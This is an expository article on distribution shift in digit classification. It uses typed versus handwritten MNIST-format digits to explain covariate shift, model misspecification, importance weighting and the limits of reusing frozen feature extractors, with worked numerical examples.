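# Distribution shift from mixed subpopulations in image classification: using features learned on one population for another

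## Typed and handwritten digits, and a classifier in two parts

An image classifier assigns each image one label from a fixed list. Its developers fit it to labelled examples, and they can expect its test accuracy to hold only while new images come from the same source. Distribution shift occurs when the images in use follow a different probability distribution from the training images. Often the shift comes from a mixture of populations, where a population is a source of images with its own distribution. A second population joins the first, with the same labels but a different rendering, meaning a different way of depicting the same things.

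Digit recognition is a simple example of the problem. Suppose a developer trains a classifier on handwritten digits, and an office then uses it on forms that also contain typed digits. The task is the same, and a person who can read one kind of digit can read the other. Whether the classifier labels the typed digits correctly depends on which properties of the handwritten images it relies on.

### The two sets of images

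The handwritten population is MNIST, a standard test collection in machine learning. In *The MNIST Database*, LeCun, Cortes and Burges describe 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images, each a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels with values from 0 for background to 255 for full ink. They scaled every digit to fit a 20 by 20 pixel box, then placed its centre of mass at the middle of the larger grid. Each image is therefore a list of 784 numbers, labelled as one of ten digits.

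MNIST itself mixes digits from two groups of writers. NIST, the American standards agency, had collected digits from Census Bureau employees and high-school students, and designated the employees' digits for training and the students' for testing. The employees wrote much more cleanly. LeCun and colleagues wanted results that did not depend on which group's digits were used for training and which for testing, so they built new training and test sets, each half from employees and half from students, with no writer appearing in both sets.

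Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, later reconstructed MNIST's processing and traced each image to its writer. They found that the students' digits fill the first half of the test set, although the database's own page has the halves the other way round. They also recovered 50,000 test digits that the makers of MNIST had never distributed. A small convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position of an image, misclassified 0.82% of the official test digits and 1.08% of the recovered ones. The error rate was therefore only about a quarter of a percentage point higher on new digits from the same population, even after 25 years of researchers tuning their methods on the official set. Yadav and Bottou concluded that a shifting distribution is far more dangerous than an overused test set.

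Magre and Brown's (2022) *Typography-MNIST (TMNIST)* is a close counterpart to the typed population. It contains characters from Google Fonts, a free font library, rendered in the MNIST format. The digit file holds 29,900 images, one of each digit in each of 2,990 font styles. A script draws each character in black on white, inverts the colours, crops the image, scales it to 20 by 20 pixels without distorting it, pads it to 28 by 28 and moves the character's centre of mass to the middle.

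These steps deliberately copy MNIST's, which removes some uninteresting explanations for any loss of accuracy. Digit collections often differ merely in how the digits are framed. *Feature-Level Domain Adaptation* (2015) compared MNIST with USPS, another handwritten set, after resizing both to 16 by 16 pixels, and the USPS digits still filled more of the image. Typed and handwritten digits in the MNIST format have nearly the same size, position and polarity. Even small differences can matter, though. Yadav and Bottou found a rounding error that leaves the average MNIST digit half a pixel off centre, which is too little to notice by eye, and training on correctly centred digits gave substantially worse results on the official test set.

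The visible difference between typed and handwritten digits is in their rendering. In *Morpho-MNIST*, Castro, Tan and colleagues (2018) measured the rendering of handwritten digits, computing each digit's stroke thickness from the distance between the middle line of the stroke and its edge, and its slant as the shear angle needed to make the digit upright. Thickness varies with the pen, the force of the hand and the rescaling of the original scans. Slant varies so much that character-recognition systems commonly straighten digits before classifying them. In LeCun and colleagues' error table, straightening reduces a linear classifier's error from 12.0% to 8.4%.

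In a font, by contrast, a designer fixes the stroke width, and an italic leans all ten digits by about the same angle. Many typefaces add serifs, the small finishing strokes at the ends of lines, which hardly anyone writes by hand. The shapes of some digits differ as well:

- A handwritten 1 is often a single bare stroke. A typed 1 usually has a flag at the top and may have a foot, and in some old-style fonts it looks like a small capital I, which the cropping step then enlarges to full height.
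- Many people leave the top of a 4 open, while most fonts close it.
- A typed 7 is a bar and a diagonal. By hand the diagonal may bend, and some writers put a stroke through it.

One person's handwritten 7s also differ from each other, whereas a font always produces the same 7. Typography-MNIST therefore has plenty of variety between styles but none within a style.

### The extractor and the head

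The oldest image classifiers worked directly on pixels. *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) describes Rosenblatt's Perceptron of 1957, which computed a linear function of a 20 by 20 grid of light readings and used its sign to choose between two classes. A modern network usually still ends in a linear function, but applies it to computed features instead of pixels.

The feature extractor is everything before that last layer. It maps an image x to a feature vector φ(x), a list of d numbers. The head turns the list into ten scores, one for each digit:

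scores: s = Wφ(x) + b

Here W is a table of weights with ten rows and d columns, and b is a list of ten constants. The softmax then converts the scores into probabilities:

p̂(k | x) = exp(s_k) / (exp(s_0) + … + exp(s_9))

If the score for 7 is 4, the score for 1 is 2 and the other eight scores are 0, the softmax gives 78% to 7, 11% to 1 and a little over 1% to each of the rest. The ten probabilities always sum to one, and there is no eleventh output for an image unlike anything in training.

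*Beyond Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) uses a network with two convolutional layers, followed by layers of 120 and 84 units and an output layer. After training on MNIST, the network classified 99.1% of the test digits correctly. The paper then uses the output of the 84-unit layer to represent each image in a separate statistical comparison. In the notation above, d is 84, and the head consists of 850 numbers (84 weights and one constant for each of the ten digits).

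Training means choosing these numbers to make a loss small. The usual loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log p̂(y | x) over the training images, where y is the correct label. It is large when the classifier gives the correct digit a low probability. A developer who trains the whole network adjusts the filters inside φ along with W and b, so the features change to suit the data. A developer who trains only the head keeps φ fixed, computes φ(x) once for each image, and fits W and b to the results. This is ordinary logistic regression with ten classes. The fit runs quickly and, because the loss is convex, cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum.

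Reusing an extractor avoids the cost of training a new one and helps when labels are scarce. Lemberger and Panico (2020), in *A Primer on Domain Adaptation*, explain that a model trained on a large general task can supply features for a narrower one, so the narrower task needs far less data. The practice is routine. For example, Maia Polo, Izbicki and colleagues (2022), in *A unified framework for dataset shift diagnostics*, froze all but the last layer of VGG-16, a large pre-trained image network, and fitted a logistic regression on top.

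MNIST offers some evidence that a classifier's accuracy depends mostly on its features. In the error table of LeCun and colleagues, a linear classifier on raw pixels misclassifies 12.0% of test digits, and the convolutional network LeNet-4 misclassifies 1.1%. Replacing LeNet-4's last layer with a nearest-neighbour rule, which copies the label of the most similar training examples, again gives an error of 1.1%, so the choice of head hardly matters there. But the features and test images all come from the same population, so these results don't show how useful the features are on typed digits.

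### Kinds of shift

The joint distribution of images x and labels y factors in two ways, p(x, y) = p(x) p(y | x) = p(y) p(x | y). The standard kinds of shift differ in which factor changes between training and use. Their names vary by author. For example, Lemberger and Panico call label shift "prior shift".

- Covariate shift: p_train(x) ≠ p_test(x), while p_train(y | x) = p_test(y | x). The same writers swap ballpoints for felt pens. Thick strokes become more common, and each digit keeps its label.
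- Label shift: p_train(y) ≠ p_test(y), while p_train(x | y) = p_test(x | y). The same writers fill in years instead of telephone numbers, so there are more 2s and 0s, drawn as before.
- Concept shift: p_train(y | x) ≠ p_test(y | x), while p(x) stays the same in the strict definition. A stroke with a long upstroke at its top counts as a 1 in one country's archive and as a 7 in another's.
- Subpopulation shift: the data are a mixture over groups g, p(x, y) = Σ_g p(g) p(x, y | g), and the shares p(g) change while each group stays as it was. *Deep Hypothesis Tests Detect Clinically Relevant Subgroup Shifts in Medical Images* (2023) has an example with MNIST, in which the training data contain both intact and partly covered digits and the later data only covered ones.

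A shift can belong to more than one kind. When typed digits join handwritten ones, the shares of two groups change, so this is subpopulation shift (the term also covers a group whose share in training was zero). It is covariate shift too, as a short calculation shows. In a mixture, the probability of a label given an image is

p(y | x) = Σ_g p(g | x) p(y | x, g)

where g is "typed" or "handwritten". A typed 7 is still a 7: once the image is fixed, its origin makes no difference to the right label, so p(y | x, g) is the same for both groups. The weights p(g | x) sum to one and drop out. Hence p(y | x) does not depend on the mix, and only p(x) does. The exceptions are strokes that a font designer and a hurried writer would label differently, and these must be rare.

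Maia Polo and colleagues tested a similar case by comparing pure MNIST with mixtures in which the share of USPS digits rose from 0 to 50%. Their tests promptly detected a change in p(x) and in p(x | y), but found no evident change in p(y) or p(y | x), as one would expect here. This is supporting evidence rather than proof, because both sets are handwritten and each test had only about 300 held-out images per data set.

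So "covariate shift" is the correct description, since the true rule for labelling images is the same for typed and handwritten digits, but the standard correction is hard to apply here. It weights each training image by the density ratio p_test(x) / p_train(x), which is how much more probable the image is in use than in training. As Lemberger and Panico point out, the ratio stays finite only if p_train(x) is above zero wherever p_test(x) is. Typed and handwritten digits barely overlap in pixel space, so a handwritten training set has almost no examples that look typed. Almost anyone could tell the two apart by the even edges, serifs and exact curves of typed digits, except for fonts that imitate handwriting and the occasional 1 that is just a bar.

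This lack of overlap makes the typed digits a hard case. A difference between distributions can be harmless by itself. *Failing Loudly* (2018) reports that even MNIST's training and test sets differ detectably. The training 6s lean slightly further to the right, and a statistical test on the pixels gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. The paper also checked whether the difference was harmful and classified it as harmless.

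### How much of the second population is in training

The mixing proportion α is the share of a data set that consists of typed digits. For a typed image with no handwritten lookalike, the density ratio is α_test / α_train, and for a handwritten image with no typed lookalike it is (1 − α_test) / (1 − α_train). The form of the problem depends on α_train.

- Typed digits appear only in use. Here α_train is zero and the ratio for typed images is infinite, so no weighting of the training images can stand in for the missing ones. NIST's original division had a milder version of this problem, with employees in training and students in the test.
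- Training contains a few typed digits. Suppose that they make up 1% of 60,000 training images and half of the images in use. That is 600 typed images, about 60 for each digit, and each would need a weight of 50 while a handwritten image would need about 0.5. A correction exists, but it leans heavily on very few examples.
- Both training and use contain typed digits in known shares. If the shares are equal, every ratio is one and no correction is necessary. If they differ, the developer can compute the weights directly. The makers of MNIST chose equal shares when they put half employees and half students into each set.

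If the extractor is fixed, there may be no W and b that match the true relation between image and label, even with plenty of typed images in training. The model is then misspecified, and the mixing proportion affects which imperfect head fitting produces.

The failure matters for safety because the wrong digits that the classifier returns for typed images often come with no sign that they are guesses. Accuracy on the handwritten test set can stay at 99% because that set contains no typed images.

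## Misspecification and why the mix of inputs then matters

A linear head, such as the one on 84 features above, is well-specified if some setting of its 850 numbers gives every label its true probability on every image, and misspecified otherwise.

With more training data, a well-specified model approaches the same predictor whether the images are mostly handwritten or mostly typed, provided that the training and test images overlap. A misspecified model approaches a compromise that generally depends on the mix of handwritten and typed images.

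### When the model contains the truth

Suppose a model gives label y the probability p_θ(y | x), and some parameter value θ* makes these probabilities exactly right. The loss is −log p_θ(y | x), which for a classifier is the cross-entropy. At a single input x, using θ instead of θ* raises the expected loss by

E[log p_θ*(y | x) − log p_θ(y | x)] = KL(p_θ*(· | x) ‖ p_θ(· | x)) ≥ 0

The right-hand side is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and is zero only when the two are identical. So θ* has the lowest expected loss at every x, and therefore the lowest average loss however often each x occurs. Tian (2024) gives this argument in *Lecture 3* and credits the first analysis to Hidetoshi Shimodaira's 2000 paper, *Improving predictive inference under covariate shift by weighting the log-likelihood function*.

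But other parameter values may fit the training inputs just as well as θ*. Suppose one of the 84 features measures serifs and equals zero on every handwritten digit. Its ten weights multiply zero throughout training, so any values fit equally well, and the scores for typed digits depend on the weights' initial values. Overlap removes this problem by requiring that every kind of image in use also has some chance of appearing in training. Two heads that agree on the training distribution must then agree in use.

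Some models need less than overlap. Three coefficients determine a quadratic curve, so a developer who knows that the truth is quadratic can learn it on one interval and extend it to another. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, worked out the price of doing so. They studied ordinary maximum likelihood, which minimises the log loss on the training data without any weights. For a well-specified model with d parameters and enough training examples n, they proved that with probability at least 1 − 2δ

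excess test loss ≤ c · Tr(I_T I_S⁻¹) · log(d/δ) / n

Here c is a constant, and I_S and I_T are the Fisher information matrices for the training and test inputs. Roughly, I_S⁻¹ measures the size of the parameter errors, and I_T measures how much those errors increase the test loss. Ge and colleagues also proved that no method can improve on this rate by more than a constant factor in the worst case. The result does not require the density ratio to be bounded.

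For a quadratic fitted on the interval [0, 2], the trace is 3 if new inputs come from the same interval and 255 if they come from [2, 4]. Reaching the same accuracy after the shift therefore takes about 85 times as much data, but the error still goes to zero with enough data.

The same holds for logistic regression. In one of Ge and colleagues' examples, the training inputs lie on a sphere and the test inputs lie on the same sphere shifted by a distance r, so the two sets share almost no points. The excess loss still shrinks in proportion to (d + r²)/n. However, this rate is guaranteed only when n exceeds a multiple of d⁴(1 + r⁶). With 84 features, d⁴ alone is about 50 million, while MNIST has 60,000 training images. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold may be higher than necessary.

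They defend the well-specified assumption by arguing that modern models are large enough to make it approximately true. That seems reasonable for a big network whose layers are all trained on varied data, but it is much less convincing for an 850-parameter head on features learned from handwriting.

### When it does not

If no member of the family is right at every input, the first step of the argument above fails, because different members are best at different inputs. The member with the lowest average loss, called the best-in-class predictor, then depends on how often each input occurs.

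When the model is misspecified, maximum likelihood still converges under fairly mild conditions, but to the best predictor in the model class for the training distribution. Halbert White derived the large-sample behaviour of such estimates in 1982. For regression, Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi state in *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2023) that the training and test distributions have the same risk minimiser if the model is correctly specified, but may have different ones if it is misspecified. *Robust Learning under Uncertain Test Distributions* (Wen, Yu and Greiner, 2014) is about this link between covariate shift and misspecification.

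### A straight line for two populations

In a simple example with one input, the true function is y = 1 + 2x − 0.5x², without noise, and the model is a straight line. In population A, x is uniform on [0, 2], and in population B, it is uniform on [2, 4]. The curve rises from 1 to 3 over A and falls back to 1 over B.

Write x = 1 + u on A and x = 3 + u on B, so that u is uniform on [−1, 1] in both cases. Substituting gives

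on A: y = 2.5 + u − 0.5u²
on B: y = 2.5 − u − 0.5u²

The best line for each population replaces u² with its mean, 1/3, because the remainder, −0.5(u² − 1/3), averages zero and is uncorrelated with u. The line is 7/3 + u = 4/3 + x on A and 7/3 − u = 16/3 − x on B. Each has a mean squared error of 0.25 × (1/5 − 1/9) = 1/45, or about 0.022, so a line is a decent model of either population.

A's line has a mean squared error on B of 241/45, or about 5.36. This is the sum of 16/3, the mean square of the difference 2 + 2u between A's line and B's own line (4 + 4/3), and 1/45, the error of B's own line.

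For a mixture in which B has share α, the best line passes through the point (1 + 2α, 7/3), because y averages 7/3 in both populations. Its slope is the covariance of x and y divided by the variance of x:

slope = [(1 − α)/3 − α/3] / [1/3 + 4α(1 − α)] = (1 − 2α) / (1 + 12α(1 − α))

With 10% B, the slope is 0.8/2.08 = 5/13, and the line is 73/39 + 5x/13. It differs from A's best line by (1 + 8u)/13, with mean square 67/507, and from B's by (9 + 18u)/13, with mean square 189/169. Adding 1/45 to each mean square gives errors of 0.154 on A and 1.14 on B. The other rows follow the same way.

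| Share of B in training | Best line | Error on A | Error on B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.33 + x | 0.022 | 5.36 |
| 1% | 1.44 + 0.88x | 0.028 | 4.20 |
| 10% | 1.87 + 0.38x | 0.154 | 1.14 |
| 25% | 2.10 + 0.15x | 0.267 | 0.519 |
| 50% | 2.33 | 0.356 | 0.356 |
| 100% | 5.33 − x | 5.36 | 0.022 |

When the populations have equal shares, the best single line is a constant, which ignores x. Its error is exactly 16 times the error of a separate line fitted to each population. So a model that is adequate for each population alone can be badly misspecified for the mixture.

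This is pure covariate shift, since the true curve is the same throughout. More data would not help, because the table already assumes unlimited data from each mixture. A quadratic model would have zero error in every row.

If A is the handwritten digits, B the typed ones and the line a linear head, the table describes the risk of reusing the head or refitting it on a mixture. The analogy is limited because a head with 84 features has far more freedom than a line with one, and may well be able to fit both populations. Whether it can depends on the features.

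### Weighting the likelihood

The density-ratio correction mentioned earlier is Shimodaira's. With w(x) = p_test(x)/p_train(x), it minimises

(1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) · [−log p_θ(yᵢ | xᵢ)]

It works because the training density cancels:

E_train[w(x) · loss] = ∫ p_train(x) · (p_test(x)/p_train(x)) · E[loss | x] dx = E_test[loss]

Minimising the weighted loss therefore approximates minimising the loss in use, even for a misspecified model. The usual guarantees require both the overlap described earlier and a finite upper limit on the ratio. Kato and colleagues assume such a limit, as do Ge and colleagues in their analysis of the weighted estimator.

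In the straight-line example, suppose that 10% of the training inputs and half of the inputs in use are from B. The weights are 0.5/0.1 = 5 for B and 0.5/0.9 = 5/9 for A, and the weighted fit is the constant 7/3. The average error in use falls from 0.647 to 0.356, the lowest error possible with a straight line.

Weighting also makes the estimates noisier. In the earlier case, where 600 typed images out of 60,000 each need a weight of 50, the usual approximation for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², gives about 2,400. One remedy, which Shimodaira proposed and Zhang, Yamane and colleagues (2020) also describe in *A One-step Approach to Covariate Shift Adaptation*, is to raise each weight to a power γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ to 0 gives the ordinary fit, and setting it to 1 gives the full correction. Values in between give steadier estimates than the full correction, but of a slightly wrong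 target. In the straight-line example, γ = 1/2 is equivalent to training on 25% B, and the average error in use is 0.393.

Weighting is the worse choice when the model is well specified. Ge and colleagues show that both estimators then estimate the same parameter, and that the weighted one has the larger error bound. They also show that, with a misspecified model, plain maximum likelihood can converge to the wrong predictor while the weighted version converges to the right one. Their proof that weighting is optimal covers only specially constructed cases, so it is weaker than their result for the well-specified setting.

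In practice the developer rarely knows the ratio and has to estimate it. Kato and colleagues note that estimating it can bias the fit and slow its convergence. Using weights in deep networks raises further problems, which are better discussed with the repairs.

The developer also usually doesn't know whether the model is misspecified. *Model Specification Test with Unlabeled Data* (2019) proposes a test for regression that uses unlabelled inputs from the new distribution. A model that fails the test is not robust to the shift. A model that passes may still be misspecified, but the paper argues that the developer can treat it as robust to that particular shift. Robustness is arguably more useful to know about than correctness for someone who only wants to decide whether to reuse a predictor.

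### Misspecification amplification

Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024) show in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning* that even a small misspecification can cause large errors in least squares.

They assume that some predictor in the family is within ε of the truth at every input, and that the density ratio is at most C. The good predictor then has a squared error of at most ε² on any distribution. Least squares may not choose it. With unlimited data, all that follows is

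test error of least squares ≤ C × its training error ≤ C × training error of the good predictor ≤ Cε²

The paper calls the factor C "misspecification amplification". Amortila and colleagues prove that it can occur with a family of just two predictors.

For example, suppose 1% of the training images and all the images in use are typed, so C is 100. One predictor is off by 0.05 everywhere, so its squared error is 0.0025 both in training and in use. The other is exactly right on handwritten images and off by slightly less than 0.5 on typed ones. Its training error is slightly less than 0.01 × 0.25 = 0.0025, so least squares selects it. In use, its error is almost 0.25, nearly 100 times the first predictor's.

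Their alternative, disagreement-based regression, compares predictors only where they differ substantially. It chooses the f that minimises

max over g of (1/n) Σ 1{|f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ)| ≥ τ} · [(f(xᵢ) − yᵢ)² − (g(xᵢ) − yᵢ)²]

The indicator 1{…} drops every example on which f and g differ by less than τ, and g ranges over the whole family. With τ = 3ε = 0.15, the handwritten images drop out of the comparison above, because the two predictors differ by only 0.05 on them. The first predictor clearly does better on the typed images, which remain, so small advantages on many handwritten images can no longer offset a large error on a few typed ones.

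Amortila and colleagues prove that the test error of their method is at most 17ε² plus a term proportional to C log(|F|/δ)/n, where |F| is the number of predictors in the family. The density ratio C no longer multiplies the misspecification term, 17ε². It still multiplies the sampling error, so the bound gives no guarantee when the training data contain no typed digits, because C is then infinite.

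The result has other limitations. Because of the constant 17, the guarantee improves on Cε² only when C is above 17. The analysis covers finite families and squared loss, and the method does not appear to be computationally tractable. The guarantee also depends heavily on the assumption that some predictor is close to the truth *everywhere*. The paper shows that if a developer knows only that some predictor has a small average error on the training distribution, no method that must choose from the family can always avoid amplification. Good accuracy on handwritten test digits gives a developer only this weaker knowledge.

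Amplification is present but mild in the straight-line example, which was not designed to produce it. The constant 2 is within 1 of the curve everywhere, so ε = 1. With 1% B in training and only B in use, the ceiling Cε² is 100. The actual error is 4.20, compared with 0.47 for the constant 2. Amortila and colleagues list how common the problem is in practice as a question for future work.

### Three parts of the error

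*Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying* (Tang, Sloman and Kaski, 2026) splits the error of a misspecified model into parts. It studies experimental design, where a researcher chooses the training inputs and so creates a covariate shift on purpose. Its models are Bayesian, so misspecification can also bias the posterior distribution.

Let f* be the truth, f̄ the best-in-class predictor for the test distribution and f̂ the fitted predictor. Writing f̂ − f* as (f̂ − f̄) + (f̄ − f*) and squaring gives

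E_test[(f̂ − f*)²] = E_test[(f̄ − f*)²] + E_test[(f̂ − f̄)²] + 2 E_test[(f̄ − f*)(f̂ − f̄)]

The paper calls these terms misspecification bias, estimation bias and error (de-)amplification. Misspecification bias is present regardless of the training data. Estimation bias is the distance from f̂ to the best available predictor. Despite its name, it does not necessarily vanish with more data, because f̂ may be converging to the best predictor on a different distribution. Error (de-)amplification is positive when the two kinds of error tend to be in the same direction, which raises the total, and negative when they tend to cancel.

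For the line fitted with 10% B and used on an equal mixture, the misspecification bias is 0.356, the estimation bias is 0.292, and the total is the 0.647 found earlier. The cross term is zero because, in least squares with a linear model, the error of the best-in-class predictor is uncorrelated with every function in the family, including f̂ − f̄. Tang and colleagues say that this term vanishes in earlier analyses of linear regression, and they present their analysis as the extension to nonlinear models.

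They also prove an upper bound, building on the work of Amortila and colleagues. Let C be the largest density ratio, B the largest distance between f̄ and f* at any input, M a limit on the size of all outcomes and predictions, and  the cross term averaged over the *training* inputs, Â = E_train[(f̂ − f̄)(f̄ − f*)]. For a finite family F, with probability at least 1 − δ, the test error is at most

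C · [B² + 224 M² log(|F|/δ)/(3n) − 2Â] if  < 0
C · [B² + 128 M² log(|F|/δ)/(3n) − √3 Â] if  ≥ 0

The sign of the cross term has opposite meanings in the decomposition and the bound. A positive value raises the error in the decomposition but lowers the limit on the error in the bound. The paper describes training data with a positive value in the bound as de-amplifying.

Both statements can hold, since they average over different inputs and the bound doesn't give the exact error. The sign in the bound comes from a step in the proof showing that, on the training distribution, the mean square of f̂ − f̄ equals the excess error of f̂ over f̄ minus 2Â. For a given excess error, a positive Â therefore puts f̂ closer to f̄, which limits how much f̂ can vary by chance.

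A positive product at a particular input means that the errors there add up instead of cancelling. For example, if the truth is 1, the best-in-class prediction f̄ is 2 and the fitted prediction is 3, the product is +1 and the squared error is 4, compared with 1 for f̄. This suggests that such an input is a good place to collect another training example, because a better fit there would remove error that currently adds to the misspecification.

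The line example also gives some idea of how tight the bound is. Training on 10% B and testing on an equal mixture makes C equal to 5, B equal to 4/3 and the cross term over the training inputs equal to −4/39, although the cross term over the test inputs is zero. Without the sample-size term, the bound is 5 × (16/9 + 8/39), or about 9.9, while the actual error is 0.647. Tang and colleagues leave the tightness of their bound to future work.

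Their polynomial experiment uses the same curve as the example above, with noise added and test inputs uniform on [−4, 4]. A method chooses ten training inputs one at a time, and the researchers repeat this 20 times. They compared four ways of choosing:

- at random from the test distribution
- by expected information gain, the standard Bayesian criterion
- by information gain with a penalty for training inputs that do not resemble the test inputs (R-I)
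- by R-I with a further factor that favours de-amplifying inputs (R-IDeA)

With a quadratic model, all four methods ended with similar errors, however much covariate shift they had created. With a straight line, R-IDeA did best, and R-I did better than random choice and plain information gain. This matches the theory, since covariate shift mattered only when the model was wrong.

The experiment is weaker evidence for the cross term. The best line on [−4, 4] is −5/3 + 2x, with an error of 256/45 (about 5.69) before noise, and no line can have a lower error, whatever the training inputs. Since every fitted predictor is also a line, the cross term over the test inputs is zero for all four methods, so any advantage must come from a smaller estimation bias.

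Two nonlinear experiments, on locating sound sources and on drug concentrations in blood, are more relevant to the new term. In the main comparisons, R-IDeA had the lowest error in both, even though it chose training inputs that resembled the test inputs least. But the results depend on tuning, and in the drug experiment some settings of R-IDeA did worse than choosing inputs at random.

### From squared error to class labels

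Digit classifiers usually minimise cross-entropy, and their users care about accuracy. The results above carry over to them unevenly.

The argument for well-specified models also applies to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, because cross-entropy is a negative log-likelihood. Ge and colleagues work through two-class logistic regression as one of their cases. The weighting identity holds for any loss with a finite expectation, and Zhang and colleagues state it for regression and binary classification.

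The amplification result and the three-term decomposition are about squared error. They would apply to a classifier fitted by least squares to labels coded as 0 and 1, since f*(x) is then the probability that the label is 1. Amortila and colleagues leave other loss functions as an open question. An error in a predicted probability may not change the predicted label, so none of these figures converts directly into accuracy.

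The central point of the line example also holds when the model predicts labels. Populations A and B are as before, the label is 1 when x lies between 1 and 3 and 0 otherwise, and the model is a single threshold on x. The rule "1 if x is above 1" makes no mistakes on A, and "1 if x is below 3" makes none on B, but A's rule gets half of B wrong. No single threshold does better than 25% error on an equal mixture. Both of these rules reach 25%, and each makes all its errors on one population. As the share of B passes one half, the most accurate rule switches abruptly from A's to B's, whereas the least-squares line changed gradually.

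Minimizing cross-entropy gives yet another predictor. By symmetry, a logistic regression on x fitted to the equal mixture assigns each label a probability of one half at every input. This is the best predictor in its class for cross-entropy, but it is no more accurate than guessing at random, even though a threshold in the same family has 75% accuracy.

Adding the feature |x − 2| fixes both examples. The regression becomes 10/3 − |x − 2|, which matches each population's best line and has an error of 0.022 on both. The label is 1 exactly when |x − 2| is below 1. But a developer with data only from A would have no reason to include this feature, because on [0, 2] it equals 2 − x and adds no information beyond x.

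## How fixed features lose what the second population needs

A feature extractor φ trained on handwritten digits can miss features needed only to classify typed digits. Training optimizes φ to label handwriting, and a head fitted later cannot use information that φ(x) omits.

### From covariate shift in pixels to concept shift in features

Typed and handwritten digits share one p(y | x), as shown earlier, but they need not share one p(y | φ(x)).

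Suppose φ sends several different images to one feature vector z, and write p_g for the distribution of population g, handwritten or typed. By the definition of conditional probability,

p_g(y | z) = Σ p(y | x) p_g(x) / Σ p_g(x)

where both sums run over the images x with φ(x) = z. This is a weighted average of p(y | x) over the images that share z. The two populations have the same p(y | x) but different weights p_g(x). If the typed images at z are mostly 7s and the handwritten ones mostly 1s, the two averages differ. The origin of an image can therefore matter when only its features are known.

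Johansson, Sontag and Ranganath (2019) give this formula with integrals instead of sums in *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations*. They state that the two averages agree for arbitrary populations only if φ is invertible, meaning that no two images share a feature vector. For a particular labelling rule, it is enough that φ never merges images with different label probabilities. For example, an extractor that maps every 7 to one point and every 1 to another is not invertible, but it keeps all the information needed to tell the two digits apart.

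Two images rarely have exactly the same 84 feature values, but nearly equal values cause much the same problem, because a linear head gives such images nearly equal scores unless its weights are very large.

### An invented example with 1s and 7s

This example is invented. Suppose the extractor detects a steep stroke with a short piece at the top left, but not the angle of that piece. Among the handwritten digits, an image with these features is nearly always a 1 with an upstroke, because these writers give their 7s long bars. Among the typed digits, it may be a 1 with a sloping flag or a 7 from a narrow font.

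Let z be the resulting feature vector, and let it be equally common in both populations. It means "1" for 98% of the handwritten images and "7" for the other 2%. For the typed images, it means "1" in 40% of cases and "7" in 60%. If 30% of the training data are typed, the share of 1s at z is

0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.40 = 0.806

The most accurate output at z is therefore "1", which is wrong for 2% of the handwritten images there and 60% of the typed ones. Adding typed training data would not change this output until the typed share, α, reached about 83%, because the share of 1s is 0.98 − 0.58α, which stays above one half until then. Beyond that point the best output is "7", which is wrong for 98% of the handwritten images.

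A head for typed digits alone would output "7" and be wrong on 40% of the typed images at z, and no function of z can do better. A classifier that takes the pixels as input could avoid all of these errors, because the image shows the angle of the short piece.

Of the 60% error on typed images, 40 percentage points come from information the extractor discarded and 20 from sharing one head. Using two heads would remove the 20 points, but only if the developer knows which population each image belongs to, and the vector z does not contain that information either.

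### Three causes of error and how to tell them apart

In the example, errors occur because the features discard information and because populations that need different heads share one. A third cause can arise even when the features contain all the necessary information. Typed digits may fall in a region of feature space where the developer never fitted the head, as happened with the serif feature in the previous section.

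A developer with enough labelled typed images can tell the causes apart by keeping φ fixed, fitting several heads and comparing their errors on new typed images.

| Cause | Observation on typed images |
|---|---|
| Head never fitted in that region | Error falls when one head, refitted on both populations, replaces the handwriting-only head |
| One head for populations that need different ones | Error falls further when a head fitted to typed digits alone replaces the shared one |
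| Information discarded by the extractor | Error stays high with the typed-only head, while a network trained on typed pixels does well |

At z, the three heads in the table have errors of 60%, 60% and 40%, and the pixel classifier has an error of 0%. The error does not change in the first comparison, falls by 20 points in the second and falls by 40 points in the last.

In these comparisons, other errors can look like discarded information. A head with 850 numbers makes some errors by chance when it is fitted to only a few hundred typed images. A *linear* head may also fail to use information that is present. Trying a more flexible head, such as the nearest-neighbour rule mentioned earlier, on the same features helps to check for this. In the straight-line example, a flexible head would fix the problem at the input x, which retained everything, but not at z.

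Johansson and colleagues made this kind of comparison on MNIST-M, which overlays handwritten digits on random colour photographs. In earlier work, networks trained on plain MNIST had reached accuracies above 55% on MNIST-M, and networks trained on labelled MNIST-M images had reached above 95%. Johansson and colleagues took representations from networks that had labels only for MNIST, kept them fixed and refitted the prediction function on MNIST-M labels. This was almost as accurate as training the whole network on those labels, so the representations had lost little of the information needed to classify MNIST-M, and most of the error came from the prediction function. This may be a favourable case because the networks were also trained on unlabelled MNIST-M images.

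### What unlabelled images can reveal

The main theorem of Johansson and colleagues bounds the error on the new population by three terms. In the notation used here, for a head f on features z,

typed error ≤ E_hand[w(z) · loss] + M · D + η

The first term is the weighted error on handwritten digits. The weight w(z) is the density ratio p_typed(z) / p_hand(z) wherever p_hand(z) is above a chosen threshold, and 1 elsewhere. M is the largest possible loss, which is 1 for an error rate.

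D measures the lack of overlap between the features of handwritten and typed digits. It is defined on the region of feature vectors that are rare among handwritten digits and at least as common among typed ones. D is the probability that a typed digit's feature vector falls in this region minus the probability that a handwritten digit's does. If the two sets of features do not overlap at all, the bound is uninformative.

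The last term, η, is what the paper calls the excess target information loss:

η = E_typed[ E(loss | z, typed labels) − E(loss | z, handwritten labels) ]

It compares the head's loss under the typed meaning of each feature vector with its loss under the handwritten meaning. For the images at z in the invented example, the three terms are 0.02, 0 and 0.58, which add up to the error on typed images, 0.60.

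A developer can estimate the first two terms from labelled handwritten images and unlabelled typed images, but estimating η requires labels for typed images. With unlabelled images alone, the developer can detect a region where the head wasn't fitted, because D is then large, but can't detect the problem at z, where the features of the two populations look identical.

η is zero when φ is invertible, and also when φ loses equally important information about both populations. For example, if 60% of the images at z were 1s in each population, η would be zero, but the classifier would still misclassify the other 40%. The developer could see that error because it would also appear on the handwritten test set.

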